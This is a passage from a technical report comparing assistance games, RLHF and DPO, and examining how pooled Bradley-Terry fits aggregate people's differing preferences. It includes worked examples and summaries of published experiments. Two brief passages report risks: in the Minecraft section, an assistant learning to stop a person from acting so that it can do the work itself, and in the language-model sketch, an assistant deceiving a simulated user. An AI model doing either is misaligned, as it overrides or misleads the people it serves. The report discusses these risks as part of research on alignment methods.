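Shah describes two further benefits. An assistant that plans its own actions can skip questions that won't affect them. A household robot that had to learn Alice's whole reward function might ask where she would hide if aliens landed, while an assistant would ask only if a landing seemed likely. The assistant can also learn from what people do during a task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch a mixing bowl without first watching her bake a whole pie on another day.

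Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in which all communication must come before any action. Removing that restriction can't make the best possible assistant worse, since it could still choose to work in that order. Shah adds that alternating between learning and acting, for example in blocks of ten steps each, doesn't solve the problem if neither module accounts for what the other will do. This matters for RLHF because many teams now update their comparisons and reward models repeatedly. These updates can correct a policy's mistakes, but each round of training still optimises the policy as if the current reward were final.

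### A test in Minecraft

Shah and colleagues' argument concerns ideal assistants. For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny settings, most with about ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant work on a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 space, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, but houses have enough structure for an assistant to infer a lot from a few blocks.

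Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, alongside a simulated person who imitated human players. The simulated person placed or broke 200 blocks when building alone and 203 with the PPO assistant, which contributed nothing to the house. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the person's actions and even a sensible guess about a block was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

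Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for correct blocks, reduced the person's count to 191. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires each move's reward and a prediction of what will happen next, and in this game both depend on the hidden plan. A neural network therefore uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves. With this assistant, the simulated person's count fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed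 rose from 71% to 80%. The assistant built 27% of the house.

AssistanceZero itself separates prediction from action. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it that way because they thought PPO failed because it had to learn both at once from the same noisy reward. The experiment is therefore not evidence against dividing the work between parts of a system. Unlike RLHF, AssistanceZero keeps a probability distribution over goals and updates it each time the person acts. Its search also predicts how the distribution will change after the person's next action, so it can plan around information it will get later. When people broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the others.

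Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a language model. They pretrained the second assistant to predict a simulated person's actions, then fine-tuned it to imitate an expert human helper. For this test they used a more realistic simulated person. That person needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

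Sixteen people also built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

These results don't establish that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with supervised training. They left out RLHF because it usually relies on comparisons between single responses, and it's hard to judge whether one step to the left is better than one step up. The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak baseline, since it learned from recordings of only nine sessions. AssistanceZero trained in a simulator that had access to every plan and scored every block correctly. Developers use RLHF for tasks where nobody can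 write down such a score.

### Guarantees for efficient learning

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithms that provably learn to play repeated assistance games efficiently. In each round of the paper's version, the person has a private preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The two start without a shared language, so the person's actions must earn reward and also come to mean something to the assistant.

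Even a small game has too many strategies to check one by one. If the person has ten possible preferences and each player has ten actions, there are 10^20 ways to pair a rule for the person with a rule for the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues in effect treat the assistant's rule as a menu. Each item is an action by the person together with the assistant's response, and the person chooses the item that best suits their current preference. A new item helps less when the menu is already good, and efficient methods exist for maximising quantities with this property.

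Over enough rounds, the algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Halving the bound on the shortfall from 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand.

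The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. Each round is a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions about one fixed preference to future work. Their result shows that efficient learning is possible under these conditions, which a chatbot and its users don't meet.

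### What an assistance game requires

An assistant can learn from people's behaviour only if it has a good model of how they behave. RLHF's model, the Bradley-Terry formula, only has to describe how people choose between responses, but an assistance game needs a model of everything a person might do as the assistant acts.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant's performance depended heavily on the model of human behaviour used to train it. Models that acted almost optimally built much too fast. After ten minutes, one had finished 99% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. Assistants trained with these models performed worst. A model that only imitated human players had finished 41%, probably because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning, one of which had finished 75%.

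People may also not yet know what they want, although the standard definition assumes they know theta. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who learns the reward only by trying things, and point out that methods that assume nearly optimal choices can fail here. If someone orders an unfamiliar dish to find out whether they like it, an assistant that treats the order as a settled preference will keep recommending it.

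Assistance games also take a lot of computation to solve. An ideal assistant would have to keep a probability for every possible reward and update all of them whenever the person acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for one agent that can't see all the relevant information. This makes it exponentially easier than the general case of two cooperating agents, but it is still very hard. AssistanceZero uses a neural network's approximate predictions instead of the exact calculation.

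Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a method for language models. Developers would write descriptions of many tasks and have one language model play a person who wants a task done. The assistant would see only the conversation. Another language model, which could also see the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had succeeded. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this would weaken the assistant's incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated person wouldn't fool the judge. But the judge would be a learned model that developers fix before training the assistant. The assistant would remain uncertain about the user's task, but a separate reward model would again decide what counts as doing the task well.

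Success in the game wouldn't guarantee that the assistant had learned to reason about its own uncertainty either. Training constrains a model's behaviour on the training examples, and many different learned programs could produce that behaviour. Some would track what the person might want, and others would use shortcuts that happened to work in training.

### Whether RLHF can teach a policy to ask

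A defender of RLHF can reply that a capable policy may learn to ask questions without being trained in an assistance game. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and says on TalkRL that methods based on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like an assistant in his sense.

A reward model can score a chatbot's questions just as it scores any other response. If people usually prefer "Which filling would you like?" to an apple pie recipe, the question will get the higher reward and training will shift the policy towards asking. A fixed reward can therefore still favour finding out what a particular user wants.

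Whether RLHF teaches a robot to ask before acting depends on how labellers judge. Suppose they compare baking an apple pie at once with making the crust and then asking what the user wants, and each labeller picks the option worth more to them. The 60% who want apple will choose the immediate pie, worth 10, over the plan to ask, worth 9. The reward model will then score guessing above asking, even though guessing is worth only 6 on average. Labellers who judge on behalf of a user whose tastes they don't know will choose the plan to ask, because they face the same odds as the robot.

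Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses, while the benefit of a question comes only later in the conversation. Developers could reduce this problem while keeping a separate reward model by having people compare whole conversations. The Minecraft experiments can't test either position, since they included no policy trained with RLHF.

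## Which approach gives better policies when models and data are limited

RLHF and direct training lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can both express the right functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, both the networks and the number of comparisons are limited, so skipping the reward model can help or hurt, depending largely on which of the two networks is weaker.

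In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues work out when RLHF does better than DPO and when it does worse. They judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, which both methods are meant to maximise. They also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward, so their results don't cover values that a single score can't represent.

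### Four cases with unlimited comparisons

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the function it is meant to learn. Shi and colleagues start by assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so that misspecification is the only possible source of error:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
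| Policy is misspecified | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The methods tie when both networks are adequate because both recover the true reward and the policy that is best for it.

An example adapted from the paper shows what happens when only one network is adequate. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question formally (A), casually (B) or in an awkward mixture of the two (C). People like A and B equally and dislike C, so the true rewards are 2, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and beta is 0.1.

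Now suppose the policy has only one parameter, s, which runs from casual to formal. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to exp(s), exp(−s) and 1, so the policy can make C rare only by strongly favouring A or B.

RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best dial setting. It turns the dial almost all the way in one direction, so the policy nearly always gives the same good answer, for a reward of 2, or 1.89 after the penalty. DPO instead looks for the setting whose implicit rewards best match people's choices. Turning the dial towards A improves the match with the 88% of people who prefer A to C, but it has the opposite effect for the 88% who prefer B to C, and it wrongly predicts that people prefer A to B. The best overall match is at the dial's starting position, so DPO returns the reference policy, with a value of 1.33. Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new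 comparisons during training can't always close this gap, even with a sampling method designed for the purpose.

The result reverses if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy, so that it must score C midway between A and B. Its best fit then gives all three answers the same score, and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO doesn't use this reward model, so it keeps information that RLHF loses and learns to give A and B about half the time each, for a value of 1.96.

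When the reward model and the policy are both misspecified, which method produces the better policy depends on the rewards they learn. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly, both methods learn the same reward and tie. Shi and colleagues construct examples where one can express more rewards than the other. Either method can win in these cases, because a reward that fits the comparisons better doesn't always produce a better policy.

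In one of these examples, the true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0. The policy has the dial, and the reward model can only return scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, respectively. These scores wrongly favour A over B, but training on them makes the policy choose C less often. RLHF achieves a value of 0.73, while DPO stays at the reference policy's 0.67.

Online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO when the policy and reward model are equally limited. It trains on comparisons between the policy's current responses, so the policy's limited capacity goes towards getting those responses right. But this version of online DPO uses new preference judgements throughout training, which developers could also use to update a reward model.

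### Testing the cases on a small model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward and compared RLHF with online DPO. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and its scoring layer.

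RLHF did better when only the policy was limited, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also did better when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their reward model being the weaker network. With neither limited, RLHF gained an advantage as they increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4. This matches their theory, since large reward gaps are hard to learn from comparisons because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows.

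The results agree with the theory, but each test gave one method better feedback than the other. When the reward model was meant to be adequate, RLHF used the true scorer itself, so it had no reward error. When the reward model was limited, it had been trained on a fixed dataset, while online DPO could use the true scorer's preferences for every new pair. Online DPO's win there may therefore be due as much to fresh, accurate judgements as to skipping the reward model. The experiments also used a simpler regression method instead of PPO, for stability.

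### How DPO can make a policy worse

In the formality dial example, DPO fails to improve the policy but does no harm. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also produce a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their example also has three responses and a policy with one parameter, s. In this report's notation, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their probabilities are again proportional to exp(s), exp(−s) and 1. The reference policy has s = 0, and beta is 1. Since A is better than B, s should increase to make A more likely.

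But suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. People prefer B 73% of the time, so DPO fits these comparisons best when B's implicit reward is 1 higher than C's. Only turning the dial towards B can produce that gap, and this also makes A less likely. The few comparisons involving A have too little weight to prevent this.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
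| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |

DPO favours B over A although most people prefer A, and its average reward falls below the reference policy's. RLHF avoids this if its reward model can score the three responses independently. With unlimited data, even a pair that makes up a tiny share of the comparisons gets enough judgements to determine its reward gap.

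The failure requires quite lopsided data. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO turns the dial the wrong way only when more than about 65% of comparisons are between B and C. Developers who drew the pairs from this reference policy would get each pair equally often, and DPO would then improve the policy. Lopsided data are more likely when developers use a dataset built from other models' responses. A reward model with the same single dial would learn the same reversed ranking, so the absence of a reward model doesn't fully explain the failure.

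### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which uses the fact that a limited policy can't act on every difference between rewards. In their example, raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount doesn't change how a policy near the reference policy should be adjusted. A learner can therefore set that part of the reward aside without affecting what the policy should do.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number, delta, to the implicit reward of each response in the data:

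AuxDPO loss = −log logistic(implicit reward gap + delta(winner) − delta(loser)) + penalty

The penalty is there to stop the deltas from absorbing any part of the reward that should move the policy. In the example, the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 split into 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the dial can express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the deltas absorb. Because the two parts together fit every comparison exactly, how often each pair is compared no longer matters.

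With beta at 1, AuxDPO would give A 51% of the time and B 19%, for an average reward of 1.20. This is a change in the right direction, but it is still below the 1.42 that RLHF reaches with an accurate reward model. AuxDPO is guaranteed to find the RLHF policy only when beta is large, because the split is accurate only close to the reference policy.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the largest model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training.

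| Method | Trained on general chat comparisons | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did better than DPO in tests of whether a model assigned higher scores to preferred responses, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. These gains are large for a change to the loss. But the main tests don't include RLHF, so they don't show how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF. Exam questions also have correct answers, so improving at them is only indirect evidence of learning what people value.

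### When comparisons are scarce

With limited data, a method can fail even if its network could express the right answer. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF and DPO for simple models whose scores are weighted sums of features. With n comparisons, the error from limited data is of order √(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (beta × n) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. If developers choose beta to suit the amount of data, DPO's error is of order √(d_P / n), and RLHF has the advantage when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

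Nika and colleagues also found that a misspecified reward model adds an error to RLHF that more comparisons can't remove. DPO can reduce its corresponding error by lowering beta, though it then needs more data.

Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can learn from fewer comparisons even when both networks use the same number of features. In their task, a response consists of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, and the reward for the second depends on just one. A reward model can learn the first token's reward by finding the few features that matter.

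As in the rhyming example, a policy has a harder job, because the first token's probability has to reflect both its own reward and the value of what could follow:

value of first token = beta × log(average of exp(reward of second token / beta))

The average is over the second tokens the reference policy might produce after each first token, so it can depend on all d features. DPO learns the reward and this average mixed together, so it can't take advantage of the reward's simplicity.

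Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between two compared responses. They prove that when only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model trained on n comparisons can have an error as low as order k log d / n. The log d factor comes from having to find out which features matter. DPO's error is of order d / n.

To put in numbers, suppose d is 4,096, which Liu and colleagues give as the size of the representation in LLaMA 7B, an open language model. With 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give:

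| Features that matter (k) | Reward model: k log d / n | DPO: d / n | Extra comparisons DPO needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.041 | 49 times as many |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 2.5 times as many |
| 500 | 0.042 | 0.041 | None |

The formulas ignore constants, so the table shows how the errors scale, not how large they would be in practice. The reward model's advantage is very large if only a few features matter and disappears at about 12% of them. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model needs 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. On this estimate, DPO would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons as a reward model, which is a modest disadvantage.

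The theorem doesn't cover such a small dataset, because its lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons here. The reward model's low error also depends on a hard-to-compute procedure that considers only rewards with at most k relevant features. For a more practical procedure, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of order √(k log d / n). With 17 million comparisons and k at 200, that upper limit is 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for DPO. The practical procedure may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish that it beats DPO.

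The proof also covers only two-token responses. Shi and colleagues argue that the intuition carries over to longer responses, since a policy still has to account for everything that could follow each token. This seems right, and longer responses could make the problem worse, but we don't know how large the disadvantage is for a real language model.

They also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of either which response was better or which was safer. The separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward both fitted at least 85% of the training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate model predicted new preferences better than the implicit reward. This fits the theory, but it also fits Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording.

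### Where implicit rewards generalise badly

Shi and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' results as evidence that DPO learns a worse reward. The results only partly support this, because DPO's implicit reward, when trained on chat data, was more accurate on mathematics and code than the explicit reward model. If DPO only needed more data to learn the same reward, it should not have been more accurate on those tasks.

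Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward on mathematics, with a different pattern of results:

| Test after training on mathematics | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward fit the original dataset well, but was little better than guessing on a second mathematics dataset. Razin and colleagues consider the difference between the two datasets to be mainly in wording, since the subject is the same. Neither reward transferred to chat or code.

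The failure on unfamiliar wording also has a theoretical basis. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward that fits its training data perfectly still ranks unseen tokens with only 50% accuracy. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if tokens with similar meanings have similar representations.

They also tested two other differences between the rewards, but neither explained the gap in accuracy. First, an implicit reward depends on the network's internal representations of the unfinished response at each token, while a separate reward model uses only its representation of the finished response. Second, an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log probability.

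These tests concern rewards, and a more accurate reward does not necessarily produce a better policy. Razin and colleagues report one further advantage for reinforcement learning. Separate reward models put larger gaps between the scores of different responses, even after adjusting for scale, and earlier theory suggests that policies learn faster when the gaps are larger. But larger gaps help only when the better response gets the higher score, because a policy also learns faster from the reward model's mistakes.

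### Comparisons of trained policies

Two large comparisons from 2024 shaped the early debate. As Raheja and Pochhi summarise them, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO was better when carefully tuned, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that the quality of the preference data mattered more than the algorithm. In the second comparison, better data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

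Shi and colleagues think PPO won in both comparisons because its reward model was good, and lost to DPO in the original DPO paper because its reward model was weak. A weak reward model can't be the full explanation for that loss, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. The early comparisons may therefore reflect how well researchers had tuned PPO as much as what either method could learn.

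*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a more recent paper, separates the DPO loss from training on a fixed set of responses. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on chat prompts using DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a simpler relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge.

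| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses from the updated policy every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, new responses from the updated policy at every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

All the trained policies relied on the same separate reward model. For DPO, each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses, and for GRPO the scores served as rewards. The 30-point gap between offline and online DPO therefore comes from whether a recent version of the policy generated the training responses, not from skipping the reward model. When the responses are recent, the DPO loss performs about as well as reinforcement learning, and refreshing them every 10 steps works nearly as well as refreshing them at every step. The results on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, followed the same pattern.

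The advantage of online training isn't uniform across tasks or model sizes. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with shared code and settings. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method related to GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for imitating correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO. On competition-level problems, the five methods tested scored within about half a percentage point of each other. Li didn't report online results for the larger models, so this experiment can't establish whether the advantage lasts as models grow. It also used no human preferences.

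Li tested 19 variants of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters and found none significantly better than plain DPO. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO at that size, but at 7 billion parameters it was the best method tested, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. These results suggest that whether SimPO beats DPO depends on the size of the model, although Raheja and Pochhi say that it consistently does and recommend it as the default for developers with moderate computing power.

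Raheja and Pochhi recommend PPO only when the comparisons cover too few kinds of response or the policy needs to explore new ones, and they estimate that training with it costs four to eight times as much. This advice fits the evidence that fresh responses matter, but developers no longer have to choose between PPO and a fixed dataset.

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use both approaches. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* calls DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" methods for aligning language models. Some recipes, including those for ZAYA1-8B and Rufus-Air, still end with RLHF. When developers use DPO online, they often label the new pairs with a separate reward model, so they still depend on that model to stand in for human judgement.

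## What is lost when many people's preferences are pooled into one reward

Shi, Song and colleagues' results on when RLHF beats DPO assume that one true reward underlies everyone's choices. Real comparisons come from many people who want different things, and developers usually pool these comparisons before fitting a reward. More data or a larger network doesn't remove people's disagreements, so every method that learns a single reward needs a rule for settling them. In RLHF and DPO, that rule follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers rarely choose it deliberately.

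### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's comparison but that the reward model doesn't receive. This includes who the person is, the labelling instructions they followed and any momentary lapse of attention.

In the paper's main example, a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

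Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, their average chance of winning a comparison. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower.

The theorem holds because, at the maximum-likelihood fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. Otherwise, a small change to its reward would improve the likelihood. In the Bradley-Terry model, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must be in the same order as the observed win rates.

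The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, rewards that can take any value, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It determines only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. That order can change if the pairs are not drawn uniformly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated judge that compared possible outcomes of a robot's push. When most of the candidate outcomes came from the model's own predictions, the best fit departed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

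Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The two rankings can differ when a response matters far more to some people than to others, as information about the Pell Grant does.

### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

Suppose response S gives standard advice about college and response P explains the Pell Grant. For 80% of students, S has a utility of 0.6 and P has a utility of 0.5. For the other 20%, S has a utility of 0 and P has a utility of 1. P has the higher average utility, 0.60 compared with 0.48 for S, even though most students slightly prefer S.

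Which response wins more comparisons depends on kappa, the reliability of people's choices:

| Kappa | Majority choosing S | Minority choosing S | Everyone choosing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.005% | 58% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 80% |

When kappa is 1, P wins more often and gets the higher reward, which is correct by average utility. Raising kappa to 10 makes choices more reliable, but S then gets the higher reward despite its lower average utility.

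This happens because noisy choices contain information about how much people care. Someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random, while someone with a strong preference rarely picks the other option. For small differences in utility, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, so each person moves the win rate away from 50% roughly in proportion to the strength of their preference:

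win rate of S ≈ 1/2 + (kappa / 4) × (average utility of S − average utility of P)

With kappa at 1, this gives 47%, which matches the exact figure. With kappa at 10, the minority's preference lies on the flat part of the curve, where its strength barely affects the comparisons. Those students choose P more than 99.99% of the time, and would still choose it 99.3% of the time if they cared half as much. Without any noise, S would win 80% of comparisons whether P was worth 1 to the minority or only 0.01. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

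Reading strength from noise also requires everyone to have the same kappa, because choices alone can't separate strong preferences from reliable choosing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, if the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the people who care most have the least influence on the reward because they choose most consistently. For example, the variance on a pair is 0.20 for someone who picks S over P 73% of the time and zero for someone who always picks P.

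### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a quantity called distortion. For each population, the paper divides the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of that. A policy that always gave students response S would have a ratio of 0.60 to 0.48, or 1.25.

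Their theory puts every utility between 0 and 1, and assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same kappa. If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(kappa / 2) × (1 + exp(−kappa)) / (1 − exp(−kappa))

This is 1.08 when kappa is 1 and 5.0 when it is 10. For large kappa, it is about kappa/2.

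The proof constructs a population in which comparisons can't identify the best response. With kappa at 10, suppose 4.8% of people value one response at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few people with strong preferences balance the many with weak ones, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the rest. If there are many responses, a method would be very unlikely to pick it.

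If each person contributes several comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response by using which choices came from the same person. The bound still applies to RLHF, and to any method that gives very little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. This gives it the best possible guarantee on average utility. The logistic curve is never steeper than its slope at zero, and over the possible range of utilities it never falls below a known straight line. These two limits determine how far behind in average utility a policy can be while still winning half its comparisons. Gölz and colleagues extend the guarantee to Nash learning with a KL penalty, provided that the comparison is with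 policies no further from the reference policy. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also reports this result.

The guarantee covers the worst case but doesn't make every decision right. With kappa at 10 and no penalty, Nash learning too would always give students response S, because S wins 58% of comparisons.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. The table gives the approximate distortion for large kappa, with and without a KL limit, which is a fixed cap on how far the policy may move from the reference policy:

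| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | kappa/2 | kappa/2 |
| Nash learning | kappa/2 | kappa/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between kappa and a multiple of kappa² | Can grow exponentially with kappa |

Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can express any distribution over responses. Under that assumption, DPO is equivalent to RLHF and so has the same distortion.

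The exponential growth comes from fitting rewards mainly to comparisons with a response that the policy will hardly ever give. Take three responses, A, B and C, with kappa at 10. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 4,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. Both almost always lose, but B loses slightly less often because its few supporters always choose it. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, even though A's average utility is about 400 times B's and 73% of people would choose A over B.

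This error is harmless if the policy can answer C. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and almost never gives C. Suppose also that the KL limit is too tight to change that. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to B and loses a factor of about 400 in average utility. With kappa at 5 and the same utilities, the factor can't exceed about 11.5, whatever the size of the minority.

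Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing each independently. Both results require comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. They don't establish how large the distortion is when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as many of InstructGPT's did.

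*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards, and defends it in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Kappa may also be modest in practice. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, kappa is about 4.6. The guarantee for Nash learning is then 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

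### Why pairs hide different types of people

Developers could avoid much of this loss if they could work out which kinds of people their labellers were. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one pairwise comparison per person is not enough to do this in general, however many people take part.

The proof uses two groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences. If one group chooses A over B 88% of the time, the other does so 12% of the time, and together they choose A 50% of the time. Every pair splits evenly in this way, so the pooled data look the same as they would if nobody had any preference.

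Asking people to pick their favourite of three responses can reveal whether they have opposing preferences or no preference. Suppose half of people like long summaries and half like short ones. The first group gives a short, a medium and a long summary utilities of −2, 0 and 2, and the second group reverses them. With kappa at 1, every pair splits 50–50, but when people choose from all three, 44% pick the short summary, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. People with no preference would choose each a third of the time.

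Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough, that the responses people see don't depend on their tastes, and that extreme tastes are rare enough. Having each person compare many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features.

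Some developers already collect the information needed to link one person's choices, then discard it. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's labellers rank responses, then broke each ranking into pairs. This stops similar responses from splitting the vote but loses the record of which choices came from the same person.

Even when labellers are clearly divided, they may not have different values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or arises because labellers had to choose a winner when neither response seemed better.

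### What direct methods can recover

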